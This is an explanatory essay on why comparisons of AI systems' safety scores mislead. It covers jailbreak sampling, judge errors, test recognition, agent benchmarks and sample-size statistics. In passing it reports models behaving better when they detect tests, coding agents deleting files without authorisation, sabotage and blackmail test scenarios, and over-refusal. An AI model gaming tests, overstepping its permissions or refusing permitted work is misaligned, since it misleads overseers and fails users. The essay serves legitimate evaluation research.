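In Chouldechova and colleagues' main example, Huang and colleagues compared two methods of attacking the same chatbot, Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method had a success rate of 0.89, and an older one had 0.31. But the new method collected 392 answers to each harmful request, 8 under each of 49 settings, and an automatic scorer picked the most promising one for the judge. The older method got one answer per request. So 0.89 is in effect the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, while 0.31 is the chance of success in a single try.

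Even if each try has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 percent. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two figures.

The same mismatch would invalidate a comparison between delegates. In the invented example, A produces a faulty release on 0.2 percent of tasks and B on 0.1 percent. Suppose testers give A one attempt at each task and B 392, and count a task as failed if any attempt is faulty. If attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard, A fails 0.2 percent of tasks and B about 32 percent, although B is half as likely to fail on any single attempt.

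Giving both systems the same number of tries makes their scores measure the same thing, but the ranking can still depend on which number the testers choose. Suppose one chatbot always fulfils a fifth of harmful requests and never fulfils the rest. It scores 20 percent whether testers try each request once or 49 times. A second chatbot has a 5 percent chance of fulfilling any harmful request on each try, so it scores 5 percent after one try and about 92 percent after 49. The second chatbot is safer against someone who asks once, but far less safe against someone who keeps asking.

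Real models show something similar. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2 and drew 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the settings that made answers most random. As randomness increased, the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

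Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks work better than repeating a plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods, giving each about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of one plain try. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method had a success rate of 0.88, most scored below 0.6, and the baseline scored 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each plain request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers very random, the success rate was 0.83. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, but most of the apparent gain over the baseline could have come from asking more often.

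### Requests that broke no rule

The requests themselves can also undermine a comparison. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 categories. In some categories, models fulfilled 80 to 94 percent of them with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many of them harmless, which is a better explanation for the high rates than very unsafe models. The adult-content category, for example, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

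When a safety test's list of harmful requests includes harmless ones, the test counts each helpful answer to them as a failure. This raises some systems' failure scores more than others', so a system that refuses too much looks safer than one that can tell a question about dating from a request for help with a crime. Two systems that refuse every truly harmful request could therefore receive very different scores.

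### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose now that the requests are good and the number of tries is the same. The judge still has to recognise harm. Let α be the true share of a system's answers that are harmful. The judge flags some fraction of these correctly, its true-positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some fraction of the harmless answers, which make up the remaining 1 − α, and this fraction is its false-positive rate (FPR). Adding the two groups gives the score to expect:

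**Expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)**

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right about 80 percent of the answers from both. The expected scores are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. One can work backwards from these figures to the judge's errors:

| | True rate | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Expected score |
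|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.50 | 76% | 16% | 0.46 |
| The other | 0.50 | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |

The judge is lenient with one system's answers and strict with the other's, and its overall accuracy doesn't show this. Reporting that "the judge agrees with humans 80 percent of the time" would therefore not make the two systems' scores comparable.

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems, its scores rank them correctly as long as it is more likely to flag a harmful answer than a harmless one. However, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's true positive and false positive rates, so it is smaller than the true gap. When harms are rare, even a small difference between the false positive rates on the two systems can reverse the ranking. Suppose A's true rate of harmful answers is 0.2 percent and B's is 0.1 percent, and the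 judge flags 90 percent of harmful answers and 1 percent of harmless ones. A then scores 1.18 percent and B 1.09 percent, although A's true rate is twice B's. If the judge instead flags 1.2 percent of B's harmless answers because B writes in an unusual style, B scores 1.29 percent and appears worse than A.

Judges' error rates can differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often marked a type of safe response characteristic of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Another study they cite found that judges built on language models favour their own output. Testers can correct a score by solving the formula for α, which gives (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), but they need each system's own TPR and FPR. To estimate these, people have to check some of each system's answers by hand, and Chouldechova and colleagues say few attack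 studies report such checks.

### When the system recognises the test

Even a perfect judge can score only how a system behaves during the test, which may differ from how it behaves in real use. Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its score understates its true rate of misbehaviour, and the understatement is largest for the systems that are best at recognising tests.

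Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one system misbehaves in 4 percent of real cases and recognises half its tests, while another misbehaves in 3 percent and recognises a tenth. If both behave perfectly on the tests they recognise and normally on the rest, the first will misbehave in 2 percent of tests and the second in 2.7 percent. The first system will look safer even though it misbehaves more often in real cases.

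| True rate of misbehaviour | Tests recognised | Score if recognition prevents all misbehaviour | Score if it prevents half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 3% |
| 3% | 10% | 2.7% | 2.85% |

In the last column, recognising a test prevents only half of the misbehaviour, and the scores again put the systems in the right order. So the size of the bias depends on how often each system recognises a test and on how much it then changes its behaviour. Much better evidence exists about how often systems recognise tests than about how much their behaviour then changes.

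In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest, which suggests that the problem is growing.

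These scores are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues found that a question that worked well for one model could leave another scoring near chance, and that using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08. The result also depended on which model had written the answers in the "real use" transcripts, which explained 11 percent of the variation in how test-like those transcripts seemed, enough to change the models' ranking. More important for a principal, the experiment measures what a model can recognise when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted or what it does next. The 0.89 therefore can't go into the table above as a share of tests recognised.

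The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that intervene inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, and the model's safety-relevant behaviour shifted. The effect in ordinary use may often be small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1 percent between their behaviour in test and non-test settings, and another in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. The bias can also make a system look less safe, because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may behave worse once it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

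*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognizes a test. The same paper found that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity, whether or not they mentioned it. Comparing two systems would require using the same method to measure how recognition affects each one, and none of these studies does that.

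### Comparing against a fixed yardstick

MLCommons, an industry consortium, built one of the largest comparisons meant to avoid some of these faults. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang, Vanschoren et al., 2025) describes the test, which gives a chatbot prompts from 12 categories of hazard and assigns it one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The grade depends mainly on how the chatbot's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of a fixed reference system.

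Comparing each system with a reference system is a sensible way to deal with an arbitrary choice of prompts. If the prompts are unusually hard, the reference system's rate of unsafe responses rises along with the other systems' rates, so the ratio of a system's rate to the reference system's changes less than either rate does. Reporting grades instead of exact rates also discourages people from reading meaning into a difference of half a percentage point.

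But dividing a system's score by a reference system's score does not remove the judge's errors. Suppose a system truly gives unsafe answers 1 percent of the time and the reference system 2 percent. If the judge catches 90 percent of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones, the expected scores are 1.89 and 2.78 percent. The system's rate then appears to be 68 percent of the reference's, when it is actually 50 percent. Grades can also hide real differences. If one grade covered rates from half the reference's to one and a half times it, two systems with that grade could have unsafe-answer rates that differ by a factor of three. Grades are also of little use to someone who needs help in a language or line of work that the test prompts leave out.

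### Comparing without a benchmark

A Norwegian municipality that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions has no benchmark for testing its safety. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, present a method for such cases. Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses three language models. An auditor plays the user and probes for bad behaviour, the system under test replies, and a judge grades each conversation by severity from 0, a critical failure, to 4. The tool converts the average grade into a score out of 100 and reports the share of critical failures separately.

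The scores are meaningful only for a fixed set of scenarios, grading rules, auditor, judge and number of runs. Changing any of these creates a different test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Gautam and colleagues keep everything but the system constant, which secures what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence.

Validity is harder to establish when there are no correct answers to check scores against, so the researchers used three other checks. First, they compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed, to see whether the score responds to safety at all. In every reliable set-up, a randomly chosen score from an ordinary model was higher than one from an altered copy at least 89 percent of the time. Second, they measured how much of the variation in scores came from each part of the test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system under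 test accounted for 0.52, the auditor for 0.28 and the judge for 0.25 (these shares overlap and need not add up to 1). Third, they reran the tests. For ordinary models, the score after one run differed from the ten-run score by an average of 8.3 points, and this gap fell to 0.9 points after nine runs.

The scores depended a good deal on the choice of judge and auditor. The smallest judge passed or underrated 44 percent of the failures that a much stronger judge rated as severe, while the two larger local judges did so about 10 percent of the time. A weak auditor failed to put the systems under pressure, while a very strong one pushed even the safe systems so far towards the bottom of the scale that the differences between them disappeared. SimulaMet's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* calls this a "Goldilocks problem" and recommends an auditor matched to the systems under comparison.

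They then compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes, using 36 Norwegian scenarios and ten runs of each.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Borealis's score minus Gemma's | Borealis's critical-failure rate minus Gemma's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27 | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis does better than Gemma in every row, though its lead in score at the smallest size is within the variation between runs. But on the scenarios about language, Borealis had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. Doing better than Gemma also does not make Borealis safe, since its largest model scored 43.7 out of 100 and failed critically in 15.3 percent of cases.

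Gautam and colleagues argue that subtracting two systems' scores largely cancels out the judge's strictness. That is true of strictness that applies equally to both systems, but the example with scores of 0.46 and 0.60 shows what happens when it applies unequally. Gautam and colleagues did not measure how much of the judge's influence was equal across systems. Their checks used only eight scenarios. Stripping out refusals also makes a model unsafe in one particular way, so a score that detects this could still miss subtler faults. The tool does nothing to counter evaluation awareness.

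### Two companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. That August, they published results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models, so the results apply to the models rather than to products such as ChatGPT.

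*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude Opus 4 acted as auditor and held about 1,250 long conversations with each model, starting from 250 written instructions. Claude Opus 4 also judged the conversations, usually without seeing which model it was grading. On most measures, o3 did as well as the Claude models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily. But Bowman and colleagues warn that the scores' "absolute values are not meaningful", because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of instructions.

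Changing the auditor changed the ranking. When Claude Sonnet 4 examined each model 50 times, mostly in short exchanges it devised itself, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models. The simplest explanation, which Simula's results suggest, is that the auditor determines which faults are found.

The testing software also suited Claude better than OpenAI's models. Anthropic had built it for Claude, and in some tests OpenAI's models had to use tools through an unfamiliar text format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6 percent of all transcripts. Such errors can make a model look safer, because a model can't misuse a tool it can't operate. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, which made them more dangerous in absolute terms. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how capable the models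 were under Anthropic's set-up, which discarded their hidden reasoning between turns.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards, although they matched o3 in one such test after OpenAI accounted for errors by its automatic judge. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. People may prefer the refusals if they can look up the answer elsewhere, but may not if they need some answer.

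A safety test can be hardest on models from the company that wrote it. For its test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had devised while attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude's good result is weak evidence because nobody had put the same effort into finding Claude's weak points. Anthropic's fictional blackmail scenarios were slanted against Claude instead, because Anthropic designed them around Claude's known problems. Given these designs, both companies were right not to claim an exact comparison.

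### Asking first and staying in bounds

Someone who delegates work to an agent, a system that acts through tools, needs to know what the agent will do without permission. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) examines the usual way of testing this, which is to show a model a proposed action and ask whether it should go ahead. In one of the test's 156 scenarios, a user asks for generated files to be cleaned up, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the Trash or permanently deletes it. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models answered every scenario five times, and Pochampally compared their answers with the majority view of three computer-science students.

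Agreement with the students was a poor guide to whether a system responds to the important features of a scenario. Pochampally, who had already seen the scenarios, wrote a crude rule that reacts to words such as those for deletion or missing information. It matched the students 69.1 percent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But in 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one important feature, such as whether the user can undo the action, the rule changed its decision in only nine pairs (19 percent), while the models responded to the difference in 46 to 71 percent. Rephrasing the question or rearranging the options also changed how often a model chose to act, by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

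Models also behaved differently when they had to carry out a task instead of judging a proposed action. For 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally gave them simulated tools and left out the proposed action. Every model then asked the user less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. When judging, it had agreed with the students more than any other model and had been the least likely to act when they would not have, so someone who chose it for its caution would have got a model that rarely asked.

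The drop does not prove that the models acted recklessly, because they were free to choose a milder action than the one in the scenario, and the two tests differ in several other ways whose effects the experiment cannot separate. The students are also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with each other only moderately. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules about when to ask, the models followed those rules at least 97 percent of the time, so much of the difference between models may come from how they fill gaps in the principal's instructions.

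Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured actions directly. They gave coding agents ordinary requests in 500 scenarios and recorded whether the agent also did something nobody had authorised. In one scenario, an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes the only copy of a set of passwords. Fixed rules checked the agents' commands and the files they left behind across about 7,500 runs, so the score did not depend on grading by a language model.

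The wording of the request made a large difference in 76 scenarios that Qu and colleagues picked by hand. They compared requests that stated what the agent was allowed to touch with otherwise identical requests that did not. Removing that text raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 0.0 to 17.1 percent for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both running in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Tested only with the text, GLM-4.6 would have seemed never to overstep. They treat the increase as an upper limit on the effect, which fell to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 when they also varied other features of the scenarios.

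The fixed rules are also sometimes wrong. In a sample of 50 runs that a person checked, they caught every unauthorised action, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which Qu and colleagues say they can fix. Until they do, an agent that often triggers that type will score worse than it should.

### Do the tests rank models alike?

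Qu and colleagues give the clearest answer because they ran the same three models in four frameworks. A framework is the software that gives a model its tools and determines when the model must stop for approval. Each figure is the share of runs that included an unauthorised action.

| Framework | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
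| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI. The differences between models in Gemini CLI are small enough to be chance. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, has the lowest rate for every model. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more of their tasks than agents in the other frameworks, so their low rates do not come from doing less. Someone choosing among these options would gain more from choosing the framework carefully than from choosing the model carefully.

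Changing the scenarios can have an effect of similar size. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that adapts its scenarios to draw out unauthorised actions, found them in 19.5 percent of harmless tasks, compared with an average of 10.8 percent for Qu and colleagues. Both studies used the same four frameworks, but not the same set of models. A test that searches harder should find more unauthorised actions, so the higher figure does not show that agents had become worse.

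DelegationBench also ranks models differently depending on which of its scores is used. Across its ten models, agreement with the students had almost no relation to how often a model carried out the proposed action when it had tools (a rank correlation of 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Models that agreed more with the students tended, if anything, to react less to the features that should matter (−0.53). Ten models are too few to establish either pattern firmly. DelegationBench and the test by Qu and colleagues have no model in common, so no one can check whether they would rank models alike.

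Safety tests can disagree without any of them being bad. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found no agreement among four rankings of twelve models, but it compared tests of different dangers, and a system can resist one danger well and another badly. If two tests are meant to estimate the same quantity and their rankings of the same systems still differ by more than chance, at least one test must be measuring it badly. To check for this, testers would have to agree on the harm, the tasks, the permissions and the number of tries before either test began, then run both on the same systems. The two auditors in Anthropic's half of the exchange came closest. They examined the same six models with the same broad question and disagreed about o3. But one held long conversations in elaborate settings and the other mostly asked short questions, so they may have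 disagreed because they were measuring different things.

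## How much evidence does it take to show a difference?

A principal who tests systems A and B sees only a sample of what each would do, and in a small sample the worse system can come out ahead. This is true even if her test measures the right thing, both systems work on the same kind of code under the same conditions, neither behaves differently because it recognises a test, and she never mistakes a good release for a faulty one.

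In the invented example, the principal should expect two faulty releases from A in 1,000 tasks and one from B. But there is an 18 percent chance that B produces more faulty releases than A, and a 21 percent chance that they tie. So about two times in five, the test won't show more faulty releases from A, even though A's rate is twice B's.

### The interval around a difference

Many published tests of language models report a score with no indication of how far luck could have moved it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies standard statistics from other sciences to the problem. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The principal wants to know each system's score on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical distance between that score and the one she observes, and for a failure rate p over n tasks it is √(p(1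 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two systems combines their separate standard errors:

**SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)**

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference. If someone repeated the whole test many times, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference.

With two faulty releases from A and one from B in 1,000 tasks each, the observed difference is 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17. The confidence interval runs from −0.24 to 0.44 points. It includes zero, so either system could be much worse than the other.

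Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their intervals overlap, but this can miss a real difference. Suppose A and B do 15,000 tasks each and fail at their true rates. A's interval is then 0.13 to 0.27 percent and B's is 0.05 to 0.15 percent, so the two overlap. But the interval for the difference is 0.01 to 0.19 percentage points, which excludes zero.

Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how much confidence intervals can change a reader's conclusion. Dreadnought leads on two tests out of three, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon leads on the third by 2.5. Only Galleon's lead has an interval that excludes zero, because that test has 5,000 questions, while one of the tests Dreadnought leads on has 164.

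### How large a test A and B need

A principal can work out the size of the test before she runs it. She first chooses a significance level, which is how often she would accept a verdict that the systems differ when they don't, and a power, which is how often she wants to detect a difference of a given size when it exists. The usual choices are 5 percent and 80 percent, and they contribute the 1.96 and the 0.84 in this formula for the number of tasks per system:

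**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²**

| Difference to detect | Tasks per system | Time at 1,000 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty releases: 0.2% against 0.1% | 23,500 | 2 years |
| Faulty releases: 0.2% against 0.18% | 744,000 | 62 years |
| Breaches: 1 in a million against 2 in a million | 23.5 million | 1,960 years |

The first and third rows require the same number of harmful events, about 70 between the two systems, because in both rows one rate is twice the other. Breaches are a thousand times rarer, so collecting 70 of them takes a thousand times as many tasks. Seventy breaches in real use would cost the principal about $350 million.

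In the second row, B's rate is only a tenth lower than A's, and the required sample is more than thirty times as large because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Delegation risk in dollars is harder to measure than the rate of faulty releases. A's cost per task averages $15 with a standard deviation of about $5,000, and nearly all of that variation comes from a breach that happens once in a million tasks. The principal would need about 43 million tasks to estimate the average to within $1.50. If she can test only 23,500, she can compare the two systems on faulty releases but can't confirm that their delegation risks are equal.

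### Same tasks, related tasks

The figures above assume that A and B are tested on separate sets of tasks. Giving both systems the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because some tasks are hard for any system, and sharing them means that neither system gets an easier set by chance. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in error. In his formula, the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) falls by twice the covariance between the two systems' scores, which is larger when both tend to do badly on the same tasks.

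Testing A and B on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to show a difference. Only tasks that exactly one of them fails affect the difference, so the size of the reduction depends on how often they fail the same tasks.

| Share of B's faulty releases on tasks where A also fails | Shared tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 23,500 |
| Half | 15,700 |
| All | 7,800 |

A principal won't know in advance which row applies, but testing both systems on the same tasks rarely makes the comparison worse. To benefit, she has to keep the result of each task, not just the two totals. A reader with only two published scores can't calculate the narrower interval unless the developers also report how closely the scores were correlated.

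Test items that resemble one another have the opposite effect. Miller's example is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so another question about the same passage adds less information than one about a new passage. When he corrected for this with Anthropic's models, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, which means the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, the same correction raised the standard error by only 10 percent, so the principal has to check how much it matters for her own test.

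Coding tasks often come in groups too. If each group has m tasks and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, a comparison needs about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many tasks. Suppose the principal takes her tasks from projects with 50 tasks each, and the correlation within a project is 0.1. She would need about 139,000 tasks rather than 23,500. Adding projects would help her much more than adding tasks from the projects she already has.

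Asking each question several times is an easier way to reduce noise, but it has a limit. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a gap of 13.2 points between two models with one answer per question, and a gap of 7.5 points with ten. Even with unlimited answers, his formula gives 6.6 points, because repeating the questions doesn't reduce the chance error from choosing those 198. He also advises against making a model's answers less random just to steady its score, because that changes the system being tested and can even increase the error.

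### When nothing has gone wrong

Most tests for rare harms record no failures. The standard error formula doesn't work in that case because a failure rate of zero gives a standard error of zero, and the interval would imply that failure is impossible. The rule of three gives a better interval.

If the true breach rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent tasks without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

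**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Any higher breach rate would have produced at least one breach more than 95 percent of the time.

A has a 98 percent chance of completing 23,500 tasks without a breach. If it does, the upper bound on its breach rate is 3/23,500, or 1.3 in 10,000. At $5 million a breach, the expected loss could be as high as about $640 per task, more than forty times the $15 in the original estimate. B has a 95 percent chance of producing the same clean record, and therefore the same upper bound, although its breach rate is twice A's. A test large enough to tell the two systems apart on faulty releases therefore provides almost no evidence about which is more likely to cause a breach.

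The $640 a task is an upper bound, not an estimate of what A costs. Someone who knows how A works may have good reasons to think that breaches are much rarer than the bound assumes, such as A's lack of access to customer data. But the case for A then depends on those reasons, so the principal should examine them rather than treat the clean record as proof.

To show that the breach rate is below 1 in a million, the principal would need about 3 million tasks without a breach. A's true rate is 1 in a million, so it would complete that many without a breach only 5 percent of the time. A system with a rate of 1 in 10 million would do so 74 percent of the time. In practice, the principal can show that a system meets a limit only if the system is a good deal safer than the limit requires. A single breach in n tasks raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the principal would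 then need about 4.7 million tasks in total, with no second breach, to show the same limit.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met an extreme version of this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software that may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Even a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and one failure is far too few for a precise estimate.

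Using the history of the software's development doesn't make the testing time practical either. Programmers find a bug, fix it and test again, and the failure rate falls each time. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes. But bugs become harder to find as they become rarer, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the six programs, that last search ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

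Another possible solution is to have several programs do the same job and use the majority answer. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can assume independence, since separate programmers may find the same parts of a problem hard. Testing for independence would require measuring how often the programs fail together, and those joint failures are as rare as the failures that made testing impractical. The same objection seems to apply to a principal who has B review A's code and multiplies their error rates.

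Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them on the limits of what anyone can confirm about software that needs ultra-high dependability. It adds that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

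Combining the test with prior beliefs doesn't help much if those beliefs are vague. Suppose a principal begins by treating every possible breach rate as equally likely. After n clean tasks, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about n/(n + m) that the next m tasks will also be clean. After 23,500 clean tasks, she should give a 50 percent chance that the next 23,500 will be clean, and only a 2 percent chance that the next million will be. To be confident about a million future tasks, she needs far more testing or some other reason to expect them to be clean.

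A tester can run thousands of copies of an AI system cheaply, which is an advantage over testing flight computers. If each task takes an hour, 10,000 copies of A would finish 23.5 million tasks in about 98 days, so testing for a rate of 1 in a million is feasible in theory. Finding 23.5 million realistic tasks that are not near-copies of one another would be harder. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate, since one false alarm in 100,000 harmless tasks would mean about 235 false breaches for each system, compared with 24 real ones for A and 47 for B.

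### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Testers can learn more from a language model than whether it failed. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of fulfilling it on another try, and testers can measure that chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict failures in much larger samples.

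They call the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure it for each request in a small test, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one specific harmful answer. Then they take the ten requests with the highest elicitation probabilities and fit a trend to them. The trend rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If p is the elicitation probability exceeded by only 1 in n requests, the method assumes that

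**−log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n**

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the probability that the worst request elicits a harmful answer. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for the worst request in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 2.67, so the worst request in 10,000 should elicit a harmful answer about 0.2 percent of the time. Another tenfold increase gives 1.78, or about 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested only 1,000 requests and saw no harmful answer could therefore still predict harmful answers at a larger scale.

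Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual results for up to 500,000 requests. The table shows the typical factor by which forecasts missed, for their method and for a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the results rather than just the highest.

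| What they forecast | Typical error, their method | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests above a set elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The 50-fold figure reflects some very large errors, since 72 percent of the forecasts of the worst request were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst request 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. Underestimating is worse than overestimating because it gives a developer false reassurance.

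The errors were much smaller in a more realistic trial that sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. However, that trial used only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and only 10,000 requests. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown and varied the model's instructions. The forecasts were again close, but the researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two listed options may not match what it does when it is free to act.

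The method assumes that requests in real use come from the same pool as those in the test, so it does not cover attackers who change their approach after seeing what fails. It also assumes that the ten highest results already lie on the straight part of the trend. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas companies may serve billions of requests. They expect the trend to continue but have not shown that it does, and the models in their experiments date from 2024.

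One experiment came close to testing whether forecasts of this kind can rank two systems. Two models wrote harmful requests, and the forecasts predicted which model would find the more effective one on a fixed budget. They were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the more common winner. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79 percent of the time. A's and B's breach rates differ by a factor of two, so this method would have little chance of ranking them. It seems better suited to spotting a system that is likely to develop problems than to choosing between two good ones.

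### The driving record

Driving provides the fullest real comparison between an AI system and people, because companies and governments record both crashes and miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. At the time, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to drive that far.

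Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has now covered almost that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimates that average human drivers would have been in far more crashes of every serious kind over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
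|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

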